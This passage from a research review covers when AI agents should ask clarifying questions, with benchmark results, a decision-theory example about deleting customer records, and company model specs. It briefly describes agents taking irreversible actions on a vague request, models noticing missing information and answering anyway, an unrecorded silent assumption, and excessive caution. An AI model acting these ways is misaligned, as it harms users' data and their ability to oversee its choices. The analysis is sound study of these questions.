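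The guarantee doesn't require the model's probabilities to be accurate. When the researchers switched to GPT-3.5, which was biased towards options D and E, the system still met its target for choosing the right plan, but it asked for help in 86% of cases instead of 67%. The guarantee does depend on other assumptions:

- New situations come from the same distribution as the 400 known ones, and each is independent of the others.
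- The person answers correctly.
- The text given to the model describes everything relevant in the scene.
- The robot can carry out the action it chooses.

The last assumption failed in a test with a robot in an office kitchen. The system chose the right plan in 87% of cases, above its target of 85%, but the robot completed only 76% of the tasks. In another test, which involved sorting toy food over several steps, the system asked for help in 92% of trials and succeeded in 74%, against a target of 75%. A robot that never asked for help succeeded in 38%.

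An office agent would have more trouble with the assumption about new situations, because a company could calibrate the agent on last month's requests and then begin a migration that produces different kinds of requests. The guarantee is also an average over all situations, so an agent could succeed on 95% of common requests and 40% of rare ones and still meet a target of 85%. The guarantee also doesn't stop the agent from asking about clear requests.

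Ivanova and colleagues tested whether such methods ask at the right times. Their dataset, AmbiK, contains 1,000 pairs of kitchen tasks that differ in one detail. For example, one version tells a robot to pour coffee into a ceramic mug, and the other says only "a mug" when there is also a glass one. In 42% of the pairs, the answer depends on the person's preferences, so the robot should ask. In the rest, the robot should usually be able to decide using common sense or knowledge of safety, for example when choosing an appliance to toast bread.

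They compared KnowNo, two related methods and a simple prompt that had the model label its chosen action "certain" or "uncertain". They used four models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3 8B. Most methods either almost always asked or almost never did, whatever the kind of task. One measure was how often a method kept more options for the ambiguous version of a task than for the clear one. The best result in the paper's table is 44% of pairs, with Llama 3, and the highest for GPT-4 is 20%. (The text of the paper gives lower figures for most methods than the table does.)

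The simple prompt often identified the intended action better than the conformal methods did. Ivanova and colleagues see this as further evidence that the probabilities models give their options are often poorly calibrated. They suggest that most methods rarely asked for help because the models, especially GPT models, gave one option a far higher probability than the others, so usually only that option remained. When they ran KnowNo on its original robot tasks with GPT-3.5, it succeeded 79% of the time, close to the original result. Those tasks involved single steps and only three or four objects, so KnowNo may work much less well on longer tasks with more objects. All the models in the comparison are older, and the results may not hold for newer ones.

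### Signs of ambiguity inside the model

A model may register an ambiguity internally without mentioning it. In *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) looked for such internal signs in three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They recorded each model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, while it read a question, before it wrote any answer. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that weighs those numbers, to tell ambiguous questions from clear ones.

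The probes were right 91% to 97% of the time on two sets of factual questions, each half ambiguous and half clear. A single neuron was sometimes enough to do nearly as well. The probes did much better than the models CLAMBER asked directly, although the models and questions were different.

A probe might partly be recognising the wording of detailed questions, since the ambiguous ones lacked details such as a date or place. If only 5% of requests were unclear and a probe was right 95% of the time on both kinds, half of its flags would be false alarms. To use a probe, a company also needs access to the model's activations, which developers of closed models generally don't give customers.

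The researchers then changed the activations of the neurons they had found and tested the models on ambiguous questions that they had originally answered directly. The change made the models more likely to decline or ask for clarification. It may not have made them better at recognising ambiguity, because the researchers based it partly on cases where a model had already declined or asked. The same change might also make a model decline clear questions.

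### Noticing a gap and carrying on

Some models write down that information is missing and then answer anyway. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, using questions that lacked a necessary fact. A second language model read the tested model's written reasoning to see whether it had recognised the gap, and the researchers compared that with whether the tested model's final answer avoided committing to a solution. People checked the method on a sample.

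The models they first tested declined to answer only 19% to 41% of these questions. The researchers then trained two open models with ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards good responses. Afterwards, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking detected the gap in 78% of cases but declined in only 64%. A version of DeepSeek-R1 detected it in 65% and declined in 53%. If the models declined only when they had detected a gap, they still answered in nearly a fifth of the cases where they had detected one.

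Gu and colleagues nearly eliminated that difference by training models to write a verdict, answerable or unanswerable, before starting a solution. A model that wrote "unanswerable" had to stop. An agent's harness could require a verdict on the request before the first tool call, though Matsnev's results suggest the extra judgement might take attention away from the work. Also, when a user is available to reply, asking for clarification is more useful than declining.

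These results make it risky to judge how well an agent detects unclear requests by how often it asks. In most of Wen and colleagues' research runs, the agent's output gave no sign that it had noticed a gap, but an agent can notice one without reporting it. How often agents ask also depends on the harness, the software around the model. Huang and colleagues found that the rate varied more between harnesses (a standard deviation of 7.4 percentage points) than between models (3.9). An agent told to ask only when "truly blocked", as in OpenAI's recommended prompt for GPT-5.3-Codex, might see that "clean up" has two meanings, decide that it isn't blocked, and delete the customers, leaving the manager no way to tell that it had noticed the ambiguity.

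## When a question is worth its cost

An agent that notices two meanings in "clean up the old customer records" still has to decide whether to ask which one was intended. Asking takes the operations manager's time and delays the work, and the answer may only confirm what the agent was about to do. Decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, provides a rule for when to ask.

### The rule

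Suppose a request has several readings. Reading *i* has probability *pᵢ*, and *U(a, i)* is the value to the user of action *a* if reading *i* is the intended task. An agent that acts now should pick the action with the highest average value:

Value of acting now = maxₐ Σ *pᵢ U(a, i)*

An agent that gets a perfect answer first can pick the best action for whichever reading is right:

Value with a perfect answer = Σ *pᵢ* maxₐ *U(a, i)*

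The difference between them is the most that a question can be worth. If that difference is more than the question costs, the agent should ask it.

In the customer-records job, suppose the agent thinks there is an 80% chance that the manager wants the records archived and a 20% chance that the manager wants them deleted. The right action earns 10 points. Archiving records the manager wanted deleted loses 2 points, since someone has to delete them later. Deleting records the manager wanted to keep loses 200 points.

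| Action | Manager wants an archive (80%) | Manager wants deletion (20%) | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archive | 10 | −2 | 7.6 |
| Delete | −200 | 10 | −158 |

If the agent acts now, it archives and scores 7.6 on average. With a perfect answer it always scores 10, so it should ask when doing so loses less than 2.4 points. If a point stands for five minutes of the manager's time, the question is worth up to 12 minutes. A one-line reply from someone at their desk takes much less than that, but waiting overnight for the manager to wake up may be a greater loss.

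The 200-point loss plays no part in the 2.4, because the agent would archive anyway. It matters when the agent leans towards deletion. The next table varies the probabilities, and compares permanent deletion with a deletion that is easy to undo, where a mistake costs 2 points instead of 200:

| Chance that the manager wants deletion | Best action if deletion is permanent | Worth of the question | Best action if deletion is easy to undo | Worth of the question |
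|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Archive | 2.4 | Archive | 2.4 |
| 50% | Archive | 6.0 | Either | 6.0 |
| 80% | Archive | 9.6 | Delete | 2.4 |
| 95% | Delete | 10.5 | Delete | 0.6 |
| 99% | Delete | 2.1 | Delete | 0.1 |

When deletion is permanent, the question is worth most at about 95% confidence that the manager wants it, a level at which many people would simply go ahead. Even at 99%, it is worth nearly as much as it was at 20%. (If the agent could also leave the table alone, for 0 points, it would do that at 95%, and the question would be worth 10.0.)

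This is also why a measure of uncertainty alone can't determine whether a question is worth asking. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) scores a question by how much the answer raises the probability a model assigns to the user's true goal. An 80/20 split between two interpretations contains 0.72 bits of uncertainty, regardless of which is more likely or how serious a mistake would be. But in the table, the question that resolves that uncertainty is worth either 2.4 or 9.6.

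### Older versions of the idea

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) applied the same reasoning to LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that read a user's email in Outlook and helped schedule meetings. A classifier, initially trained on about 1,000 messages, estimated the probability that the user wanted to see the calendar or make an appointment. LookOut could then do nothing, ask, or fill in the appointment without asking.

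The expected value of each option changes steadily with that probability, so the best option switches at fixed thresholds. Suppose LookOut scores 1 for helping when the user wants help or staying out of the way when they don't, and 0 for getting either wrong. If it can't ask, it should act whenever the probability is above 50%. If it can ask, and asking first scores 0.8 in either case, it should do nothing below 20%, ask between 20% and 80%, and act above 80%. If interruptions are more annoying and asking scores only 0.6, it should ask only between 40% and 60%.

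Users could set these thresholds themselves. Horvitz also found that people reading longer messages wanted more time before LookOut offered to help, so he added a delay. If the user ignored a question, LookOut waited and then withdrew it. When it couldn't work out the time of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the likely week instead of guessing an hour, following a principle Horvitz called "doing less".

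LookOut asked questions because its designers had given it a rule for asking. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) describes a situation in which a machine would have a reason to consult people without such a rule. In this situation, which researchers now call an assistance game, a person and a machine share a payoff, but at the start only the person knows what it depends on. The machine can't do well without learning what the person wants, so it gains from asking or from watching what the person does.

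*The Off-Switch Game*, a related paper from the same group, adds the option of proposing an action and letting the person stop it. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 20% chance that the manager wants something deleted. Deleting at once has an average value of −158, and doing nothing is worth 0. Proposing the deletion and waiting is worth 2 on average, because the manager would approve it 20% of the time, for 10 points, and otherwise stop it, for 0 points. Proposing is never worse than acting at once or doing nothing, as long as waiting has no downside and the person judges correctly.

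An agent that is certain of the goal, such as one that is sure "clean up" means "delete", expects to gain nothing by waiting to check. Assistance games describe how an ideal assistant would behave, but they can't predict what a given agent will do, because language models don't work from a written table of probabilities and payoffs.

### Taking the reversible step and saying so

Instead of asking, the agent can archive the customers and tell the manager, "I archived 12,000 customers and deleted nothing. Let me know if you want them deleted." This follows Horvitz's idea of "doing less" and also states the agent's assumption.

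Its value depends on whether the manager reads the note. Suppose that a manager who wanted deletion and reads the note gets it done for 9 points instead of 10, because of the delay. A manager who doesn't read it is left with the −2. Reading the note costs nothing, and asking first costs 1 point:

| What the agent does | 20% chance that the manager wants deletion | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Archives and says nothing | 7.6 | 0.4 |
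| Archives with a note that the manager reads half the time | 8.7 | 4.8 |
| Archives with a note that the manager reads 90% of the time | 9.6 | 8.3 |
| Asks first | 9.0 | 9.0 |

A note is better than a question when the agent's guess is probably right and the manager reads the notes. If nobody reads a note because it is at the bottom of a long report, it is no more useful than saying nothing. The agent should ask when its guess is probably wrong, because acting on it would usually mean doing the job twice.

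The comparison also assumes that archiving is reversible. If moving a customer to the archive automatically sends them an email about their closed account, the agent can move the record back but can't unsend the email.

### What can go wrong with the numbers

Most obviously, the probabilities may be wrong. Suppose the agent puts the chance that the user wants deletion at 99% when the evidence supports only 80%. It deletes, expecting 7.9 points, and estimates that asking first would have added only 2.1. At 80%, deleting is worth −32 points and a perfect answer would have added 42. Overconfidence makes the agent both choose the dangerous action and undervalue the question. A reading the agent never thought of gets a probability of zero, so the rule gives it no weight.

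The manager's answer can also be wrong. A busy manager might type "yes, get rid of them" and mean only that the agent should take the customers out of the live table. In the original case, there is a 20% chance that the manager wants deletion. If the manager's answer is wrong one time in ten, an answer of "delete" raises that chance to 69%. This is still far below the roughly 95% at which deleting becomes the better choice, so the agent should archive the customers whichever answer it gets, and the question is worth nothing. If the answer is right 99% of the time, the question is worth 0.7.

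An agent that ignored a clear answer would be infuriating, and people probably answer a specific question wrongly much less often than that. But the calculation supports asking the user to confirm the specific step when it can't be undone, instead of relying on a vague yes.

Sometimes the user has no answer to give. *A User Modeling Approach to Determining System Initiative in Mixed-Initiative AI Systems*, an earlier attempt at a rule for asking, bases the decision partly on whether the user knows the answer, is willing to give it, and would understand the question. If the chances of these three were 80%, 90% and 90%, and independent, the agent would get a useful answer 65% of the time. The question about the archive would then be worth about 1.6 points instead of 2.4.

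A poor question can make an agent less likely to succeed. Deng and colleagues gave agents handling simulated retail and airline customers a clarifier, a separate model that could question the customer after each tool call. In one comparison, an untrained clarifier stepped in about four times per task. The average number of steps rose from 24.2 to 28.1, and the success rate fell from 15.4% to 14.9%. The researchers trained another clarifier to write questions that a different model rated highly, and it cut the success rate on airline tasks from 14.3% to 8.0%. Their own version stepped in 1.3 times per task and raised average success to 17.8%. The exact figures may not mean much, because there were only 50 airline tasks and success rates were low throughout, but they don't support the assumption that extra questions are harmless.

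Finally, the drawbacks of asking questions add up over a long job. Pu and colleagues list three: the user has to switch attention, work stops until the reply comes, and too many questions reduce the user's confidence in the agent. They say an ideal agent asks when the expected value of the information outweighs these drawbacks, but they leave the full decision rule to future work.

Grouping questions removes some of the burden on the user. If each interruption carries a penalty of 1 point and each answer adds 0.1, ten separate questions total 11 points, while ten questions in a single message total 2. But the agent can only ask about the gaps it already knows about, and some appear partway through the work.

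The loss of confidence is harder to include in the formula because it changes the other numbers. Users can come to answer questions as routinely as they approve plans, so an agent that asks every question that seems worthwhile on its own could make its most important question useless.

### Ask first or act first

An agent seldom has good figures for any of this, so in practice its developers give it a default. People who favour asking point out that errors compound. In *The model won't question your premise*, Leth (2026) describes building a food journal app that tries to identify which food is causing a user's symptoms. He tested it on made-up diaries in which one food was the cause, and spent six rounds tuning the app with Claude Code. In every round, that food made the imaginary person ill about half the times they ate it. The model, not Leth, had chosen this figure. It didn't record the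 choice, and later sessions took the figure for granted.

A food that has an effect half the time is an easy case, since most people would notice it without an app. When Leth tried a milder effect, closer to what his users would have, the earlier results no longer held.

An early question is worth more when later work depends on the answer. If an assumption has a 10% chance of being wrong and would waste an hour, asking about it saves six minutes on average. If six rounds of work depend on the assumption, and each would waste an hour, asking saves 36 minutes. This is true even when every step is reversible, because a long series of small steps can take a lot of time to redo.

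People who favour acting say that constant questions defeat the purpose of delegation. If someone hands over a job at six in the evening and the agent stops to ask a question at ten past, which the person doesn't see until morning, a night's work is lost. The agent can also fill many gaps itself by looking for the answer. Developers treat excessive caution as a fault. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* includes advice for developers on turns that end before the work is done and on "caution that builds up".

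Much of this disagreement is about which requests people have in mind. There is a good case for asking before a permanent deletion and for naming a backup file without asking, and the same rule covers both. The harder cases are like Leth's, where each choice seems minor but substantial work is built on it. Even so, his example doesn't clearly support asking. Claude Code could hardly have asked about the figure unless it had recognised it as a choice, and if it had, stating "I assumed the culprit causes symptoms half the time" in its report would have been nearly as useful as a question.

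A sensible default is probably for the agent to look for the answer first, then follow the rule in OpenAI's GPT-6.2 guide, which lets it make reversible assumptions if it states them but requires it to stop before anything irreversible. The agent can do this without estimating how likely each reading is. It still has to recognise which steps are hard to undo and notice when so much work depends on an assumption that redoing it would take a lot of effort.

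### What OpenAI and Anthropic want their models to do

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that sets out how its models should behave. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised it around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. In the announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI says that as models take more consequential actions, they need to "go beyond just interpreting the specific instructions they receive", and that they should use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation, while remaining faithful to what people intend and open to their oversight.

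*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI as writing that a model that follows instructions "only literally" fails in the cases its users didn't fully anticipate, but that one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces the person's judgment with its own. Under the new Spec, the model should consider how the user might respond to relevant information or overlooked consequences, and raise these when appropriate. It should not treat its guess about what the user will eventually decide as "a decision the user has already made".

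When the manager wants the records deleted but doesn't know about the accounts team's audit, the agent should mention the audit and let the manager decide. What the manager would want on reflection gives the agent a reason to speak up, but doesn't entitle it to archive the records without asking.

According to Mowshowitz, GPT should cover the possible meanings of an ambiguous question where it can. It should check with the user when they might not endorse their own request on reflection, and ask for clarification or offer a safer alternative as needed.

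*OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports two further rules that bear on vague requests. Under the first, GPT must distinguish what a user said from what it has inferred. Under the second, it needs explicit and specific permission for side effects that would burden the user well beyond what the request naturally implies, or harm other people more than social norms allow. A user can relax the second rule, which was not possible in the August version.

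Even with the permission rule, an agent still has to interpret the request. If it takes "clean up" to mean delete, it could treat the loss of 12,000 records as the natural result of the request rather than a side effect. The rule is more useful for the order history, which the manager never mentioned.

In an example from the same report, a user who once told GPT not to let them order sweets on impulse now asks it to order a lava cake. GPT should ask whether this is a deliberate exception or whether the user would like to wait a little before deciding. Ordering straight away would ignore the earlier request, and refusing outright would give it too much weight. The question takes seconds to answer, and only the user knows the answer.

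That also makes the lava cake an easy example. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have "overdetermined answers", so they're little help in understanding difficult cases. The lava cake example doesn't help an agent that is two hours into a job and 80% sure of the right reading while its manager is in a meeting.

The October 2025 version of the Spec (OpenAI, 2025) had an older example that was closer to this kind of work, in which a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. It listed this as a misaligned goal, separately from execution errors, and told the assistant to think about which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent and to ask as appropriate. Mowshowitz notes that the new list of risks combines the two categories under "failures originating with GPT". He would have kept them separate, and for vague requests he has a point,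 since double-checking the work doesn't help an agent that has the wrong task.

In its equivalent document, the constitution for Claude published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for a word that means happy may want several to choose from, so giving just one would be too literal. Someone who wants an essay to flow better probably doesn't want its argument changed, so rewriting the content would be too liberal. Claude should look for the most plausible reading, considering the purpose behind the request and standards the user hasn't stated. It should ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous, and avoid building theories about what the user "really" wants.

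For long autonomous jobs, the constitution gives guidance close to the decision rule. Anthropic acknowledges that stopping to wait for a person can waste a lot of time, and suggests that Claude find a way to ask its question while it continues other work, or make its choices clear and reversible. A pause is most likely to be worth the delay just before a destructive action.

OpenAI and Anthropic differ less on vague requests than Mowshowitz's comparison of their overall approaches suggests. He sees a wide difference, with OpenAI relying on principles and rules of action and Anthropic on character and virtue. But both reject literalism and second-guessing, and both would want an agent to check before permanently deleting 12,000 customers just because a request said "clean up". OpenAI's rule about permission is more definite, so it is easier to test. Anthropic says more about the downsides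 of waiting, which leaves more to Claude's judgment but gives it a better idea of what to weigh.

Neither document is a reliable guide to what an agent will do. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI concedes its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. Developers can also change many of the defaults.

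## How well agents ask questions

Most experiments on how agents ask questions have the same design. Researchers take a task that agents can already do, remove part of the request, and provide a simulated user who can answer questions. Comparing results with and without the user shows how much the agent gains by asking.

### How much a user can restore

Pu and colleagues did this with 285 incomplete requests. They took 100 from MCP-Atlas, where agents combine tools from outside services, 85 from TheAgentCompany, which simulates office work, and 100 from SWE-Bench Pro, which consists of repairs to real software. The simulated user answered questions about the missing information and told the agent to use its best judgment on anything else. A model passed a task if at least one of three runs succeeded. These are the pass rates on MCP-Atlas:

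| Model | Complete request | Incomplete, no user | Incomplete, with user | Runs in which it asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 46% | 72% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% |

(The paper also gives 77% for Gemini 3 Pro with a user.)

Three models score 100% on the complete requests because the researchers kept only tasks that all three had solved. They also chose the incomplete versions so that, in half of them, the missing information had made agents fail every time. The fall from 100% to 47% therefore doesn't show how often ordinary vague requests go wrong. The more informative result is that the models regained between 43% and 67% of what they had lost when they could ask a user questions.

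Removing two pieces of information instead of one lowered the average pass rate from 51% to 39% when the agent had no user to ask. When it could ask a user, the rate barely changed, at 71% with one piece missing and 73% with two.

Asking helped much less in the office tasks. The average pass rate was 66% with complete requests, 30% with incomplete ones, and 37% when agents given incomplete requests could ask questions. GPT-5.2 asked in 87% of those last runs and Sonnet 4.5 in 79%, so a reluctance to ask can't be the main reason for the small improvement. Agents often fail these tasks even with the full request, so one good answer may not have been enough to finish them.

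The models differed most on software repairs. GPT-5.2 asked questions in 81% of runs, and its pass rate rose from 69% to 91% when a user was available to answer. Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% of runs, and its pass rate stayed at 79%. Gemini 3 Flash never asked, yet the share of tests its code passed still rose by 7 percentage points when a user was available. Since it got no information from the user, other gains of that size in the results could also be due to chance.

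### More questions or better ones

Pu and colleagues also divided each model's gain by the number of questions it asked. On MCP-Atlas, Sonnet 4.5 gained about 17 percentage points per 100 questions, Opus 4.5 and the Gemini models gained 15 or 16, and GPT-5.2 gained 7. On office tasks, Gemini 3 Pro, which asked questions in only 18% of runs, gained 24 points per 100 questions, and GPT-5.2 gained 4.

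The researchers conclude that selective questions are more valuable. But a model that asks only about the most obvious gaps will get a high average value per question. Gemini 3 Pro's efficient questions raised its pass rate on office tasks by 4.8 points, less than the 6.5 points GPT-5.2 gained from its questions. The decision to ask one more question should depend on what that question would add, which an average doesn't show.

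Another of their experiments gives a rough idea. They ran Sonnet 4.5 on MCP-Atlas with different descriptions of the user in its instructions, and measured progress by the share of checkpoints it passed:

| Description of the user | Questions in 300 runs | Gain from having a user |
|---|---|---|
| Very busy, not to be disturbed | 124 | 16.7 points |
| None | 186 | 23.3 points |
| Busy with other tasks but available | 241 | 23.8 points |
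| Sitting with the agent, waiting to answer | 266 | 25.6 points |

With no description of the user, the agent asked 62 more questions than it did with the busy user and scored 6.6 points higher, or about one point for every nine extra questions. With the waiting user, it asked another 80 questions and gained another 2.3 points, or about one for every 35. Whether the extra questions are worthwhile depends on how serious a failed job would be for the user.

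The agent also asked more questions when they mattered more, averaging 0.99 per run when the gap was critical and the user was waiting, and 0.22 when the gap was harmless and the user was busy. However, the descriptions of the users included direct orders. The agent was allowed to interrupt the busy user "ONLY" to avoid a factual failure, and the description of the waiting user ended with "Do not guess." The experiment therefore shows that Sonnet 4.5 can follow instructions about how much to ask, but not that it can work out for itself what a user's time is worth.

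A language model then looked for faults in the questions. These are the shares of runs with each fault, among runs where the agent asked something:

| Fault | Opus 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Badly put question | 63% | 77% | 45% | 52% | 97% |
| Poorly targeted question | 39% | 46% | 35% | 36% | 47% |
| Asked too much | 15% | 22% | 8% | 12% | 38% |
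| Asked too little | 25% | 25% | 31% | 27% | 21% |
| Misinterpreted the answer | 13% | 22% | 8% | 12% | 30% |

In failed runs, the share that had asked too little rose from 26% to 48%. Most of the badly put questions combined several questions in one. Whether this is a fault is debatable, since a user may answer only part of a compound question, but grouping questions also means fewer interruptions. The judge rarely objected to the timing of a question. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) studies timing separately, using 84 of the same incomplete requests and recording how far into a run the first question comes.

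Telling an agent to plan didn't help much. Pu and colleagues tried four styles with GPT-5.2 on the office tasks. In the simplest, CodeAct, the agent acts by writing code. ReAct adds reasoning before each action, Reflexion has the agent assess its own attempts, and Plan & Execute starts with an explicit plan. The planning agent asked questions in 80% of runs, compared with 73% for CodeAct. With a user available, each style passed between 37% and 40% of the tasks, a difference of two or three tasks out of 85.

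### Whether agents ask at the right times

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested separately whether agents notice that a request is incomplete, ask useful questions, and use the answers well. The researchers had GPT-4o write a shorter, vaguer version of each of 500 reports of real software problems.

To test noticing, they gave agents either the full or the short version and let them ask questions. One set of instructions merely allowed questions, and another called them critical to success. These are the shares of short reports about which the agent failed to ask, and of full reports about which it asked unnecessarily:

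| Model | Missed, questions allowed | Unnecessary, questions allowed | Missed, strongly encouraged | Unnecessary, strongly encouraged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 0% | 10% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% | 0% | 66% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 31% | 30% | 94% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

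When encouraged to ask questions, Llama asked about nearly everything, DeepSeek asked less, and Qwen never asked. Only Sonnet 4 improved on both measures. The task should have been fairly easy, because the short reports looked very different from the full ones. These models are one or two generations old, and Vijayvargiya and colleagues counted only questions asked in the first three turns.

Having a separate agent decide when to ask may work better than encouraging a single agent to ask. In *Ask or Assume?*, Edwards and Schuster (2026) had one agent look for missing information while another wrote the code. Using Claude Sonnet 4.5 on vague versions of the same kind of software problem, this system solved 69.4%, compared with 61.2% for a single agent. They report that this closed the gap with agents that had the full description, and that the system asked less on simple tasks than on complex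 ones.

*CONTRA* (2026) reports that this method still often misses necessary questions, as does simply prompting a model to ask. Its own approach generates many possible questions and then filters out the unnecessary ones. With a limit of five questions, this approach had the best balance of precision and recall for all four models tested, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It also found more of the necessary questions than Claude Code did with the same underlying model. So even these newer models leave out necessary questions that they can generate.

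Agents have particular trouble with vague phrases. Gemini 3 Flash passed 29.6% of office tasks when Pu and colleagues deleted information from them, but 19.2% when they replaced the same information with a vague phrase. This fits their observation that agents tend to guess confidently when a phrase is vague, although the comparison measured task success, not what the agent noticed.

The most recent results come from *PersonaCUABench* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users with different personas. The users leave some requirements unsaid, mostly when they want information. On those tasks, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23.0% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%. No other model asked in more than 5%.

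The models asked 609 questions in total. Of these, 24% were about a requirement the user had left out, 53% were about one the user had already stated, and 23% were not about any requirement. Some of the questions about stated requirements were probably useful confirmations. On tasks that called for an action, when the user wanted to review the work first, agents asked a question in 78% of cases, mostly to confirm.

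Agents often failed to meet a missing requirement even after asking about it. They met it in 10 of 33 cases on information tasks and 14 of 20 on action tasks. On the same tasks, four models did better when they had asked a question and five did worse. The benchmark's simulated users limit how much agents can learn by asking, and real users might be more forthcoming.

### What agents ask and what they do with the answer

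In another part of their study, Vijayvargiya and colleagues required the agents to ask questions. All six models then solved more of the short reports than they did without a user, but fewer than with the full report. Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 39.6%, about 80% of its full-report score, and Sonnet 4 solved 41.8%, about 61% of its full-report score. These figures imply that Sonnet 4 solved roughly 69% of the full reports and Sonnet 3.5 roughly 50%, so Sonnet 4's lead almost disappeared when the models had to ask for the missing information.

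Sonnet 4 explored the code first and asked about what it couldn't find there, averaging four questions per problem. Qwen 3 Coder started asking immediately and averaged six, but got only slightly more information, as estimated by how much the answers changed a numerical representation of the text. Llama asked fewer and vaguer questions, such as "Are there any existing workarounds?", and DeepSeek often asked about technical details that a user wouldn't know. Haiku 3.5 asked the same three kinds of question for every problem.

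Agents also have to use the answers they get. Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 obtained nearly the same amount of information, but Sonnet solved 40% of the problems and Haiku 27%. Qwen sometimes asked which file needed changing, was told, and then searched the code for it anyway, which wasted the user's answer. It solved 40% of problems when it had obtained a file location and 48% when it hadn't, though it may have asked for locations mainly in harder cases.

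Li, Wu and Chang (2026), in *ClarEval*, looked more closely at how agents follow up. They made 2,250 ambiguous requests from 750 short programming problems by removing the goal, removing a technical condition, or swapping a precise term for a vague one. On seeing the opening request, all eleven agents did fairly well, with questions that covered between 77% and 87% of the main points. Over a whole conversation they differed far more:

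| Agent | Missing conditions recovered | Average turn in which it recovered them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT5-Coder | 95% | 1.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 93% | 1.9 |
| GPT-5 in Codex | 75% | 1.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 64% | 2.4 |
| GPT-5 in Aider | 40% | 1.6 |
| CodeLlama 70B | 39% | 1.6 |

The average turn counts only the conditions an agent recovered, so CodeLlama looks quick even though it missed most conditions. The software around the model made a large difference, as it did in Huang and colleagues' results. GPT-5 recovered nearly twice as many conditions in Codex as in Aider, another coding harness.

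GPT5-Coder was fast because it put related questions into a single message. Qwen2.5-Coder asked one question and identified the next only after getting an answer. Li and colleagues count the bundled message as a strength, while Pu and colleagues' judge would probably have marked it as a compound question. The two benchmarks could therefore rank the same agent differently, and neither team asked users which style they prefer.

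Li and colleagues also found that GPT-4o wrote correct code for 89% of the problems once the ambiguity had been resolved, and for 9% when it had to guess. Vague terms again did the most harm. GPT-4o got 7% of the problems right when it had to guess what a vague term meant, compared with about 10% when it had to guess a missing goal or condition.

### Why people found out more

Dai and colleagues, whose agents had to pick out the intended task from 15 candidates without carrying it out, used three kinds of opening request. The averages of 22% to 32% came from the vaguest kind, and the other two gave quite different results:

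| Opening request | Shopping | Professional work | Command-line tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaguest | 22% | 28% | 32% |
| In between | 24% | 39% | 42% |
| Most concrete | 28% | 88% | 78% |

In professional and command-line work, agents mostly identified the task when the user opened with a concrete request. Shopping tasks remained hard because the candidates were so similar.

In all three settings, GPT-5.4 asked questions for about one or two turns before committing to an answer, the Claude and Gemini models for four to six, and the small model Qwen3.5-9B for six to nine. Asking for longer didn't guarantee a better result. With the vaguest shopping requests, Qwen3.5-9B was right 16% of the time and GPT-5.4 13%. GPT-5.4's short conversations barely reduced its uncertainty about which product the user wanted.

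The people who took the agent's place scored 48% on the five products with the most concrete opening requests, so their score isn't directly comparable to the models' 22%. The median model scored about 25% on the same products. Given the wide margins of error, people's lead over the best model, GLM-5.1, could be due to chance, but their lead over a typical model is more secure.

The advantage also varied by product. People identified an antacid 67% of the time, compared with 38% for the best model, and a pair of wellington boots 50% of the time, compared with 23%. But most models almost always found the right dog treats, which people found 67% of the time. On a second score, which gives credit for ranking the right product high and deducts a little for each turn, people did worse than every model. When people didn't put the right product first, they often put it far down the list, perhaps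 because few of them sort 15 similar products carefully.

Dai and colleagues then gave the models the conversations that people had conducted and asked them to choose the product. The median score rose from about 25% to 49.5%, and eight of the 14 models beat the people who had asked the questions. Since only the conversations had changed, people must have asked questions that drew out more useful information, which the models could interpret once they had it. In the customer-records job, an agent with this weakness would understand "the accounts team needs the order history for an audit" but never ask who else uses the records.

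This suggests that asking is partly a skill of its own, and the comparison across models supports that. Ability at the underlying work accounted for 43% of the variation in how well models identified professional tasks, and 50% for command-line tasks. After allowing for ability, models that identified tasks well in other settings also tended to do so in these two, which accounted for another 39% of the variation in each case. The evidence is weaker than it may look because there were only 14 models, many from the same families.

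Training improved the skill a little. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on shopping conversations in two ways, by having it imitate successful conversations and by rewarding it for ranking the right product high. On about 300 new requests of the vaguest kind, the share it got right rose from 15.2% to 19.6% with imitation and 23.6% with rewards. The share of cases in which it was confident and wrong fell more, from 53% to 31% with imitation and 19% with rewards. On the five products that people had tried, however, the trained versions scored 22.5% and 27.5%, about the same as the untrained model's 26.6%.

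### How often Claude Code asks in real use

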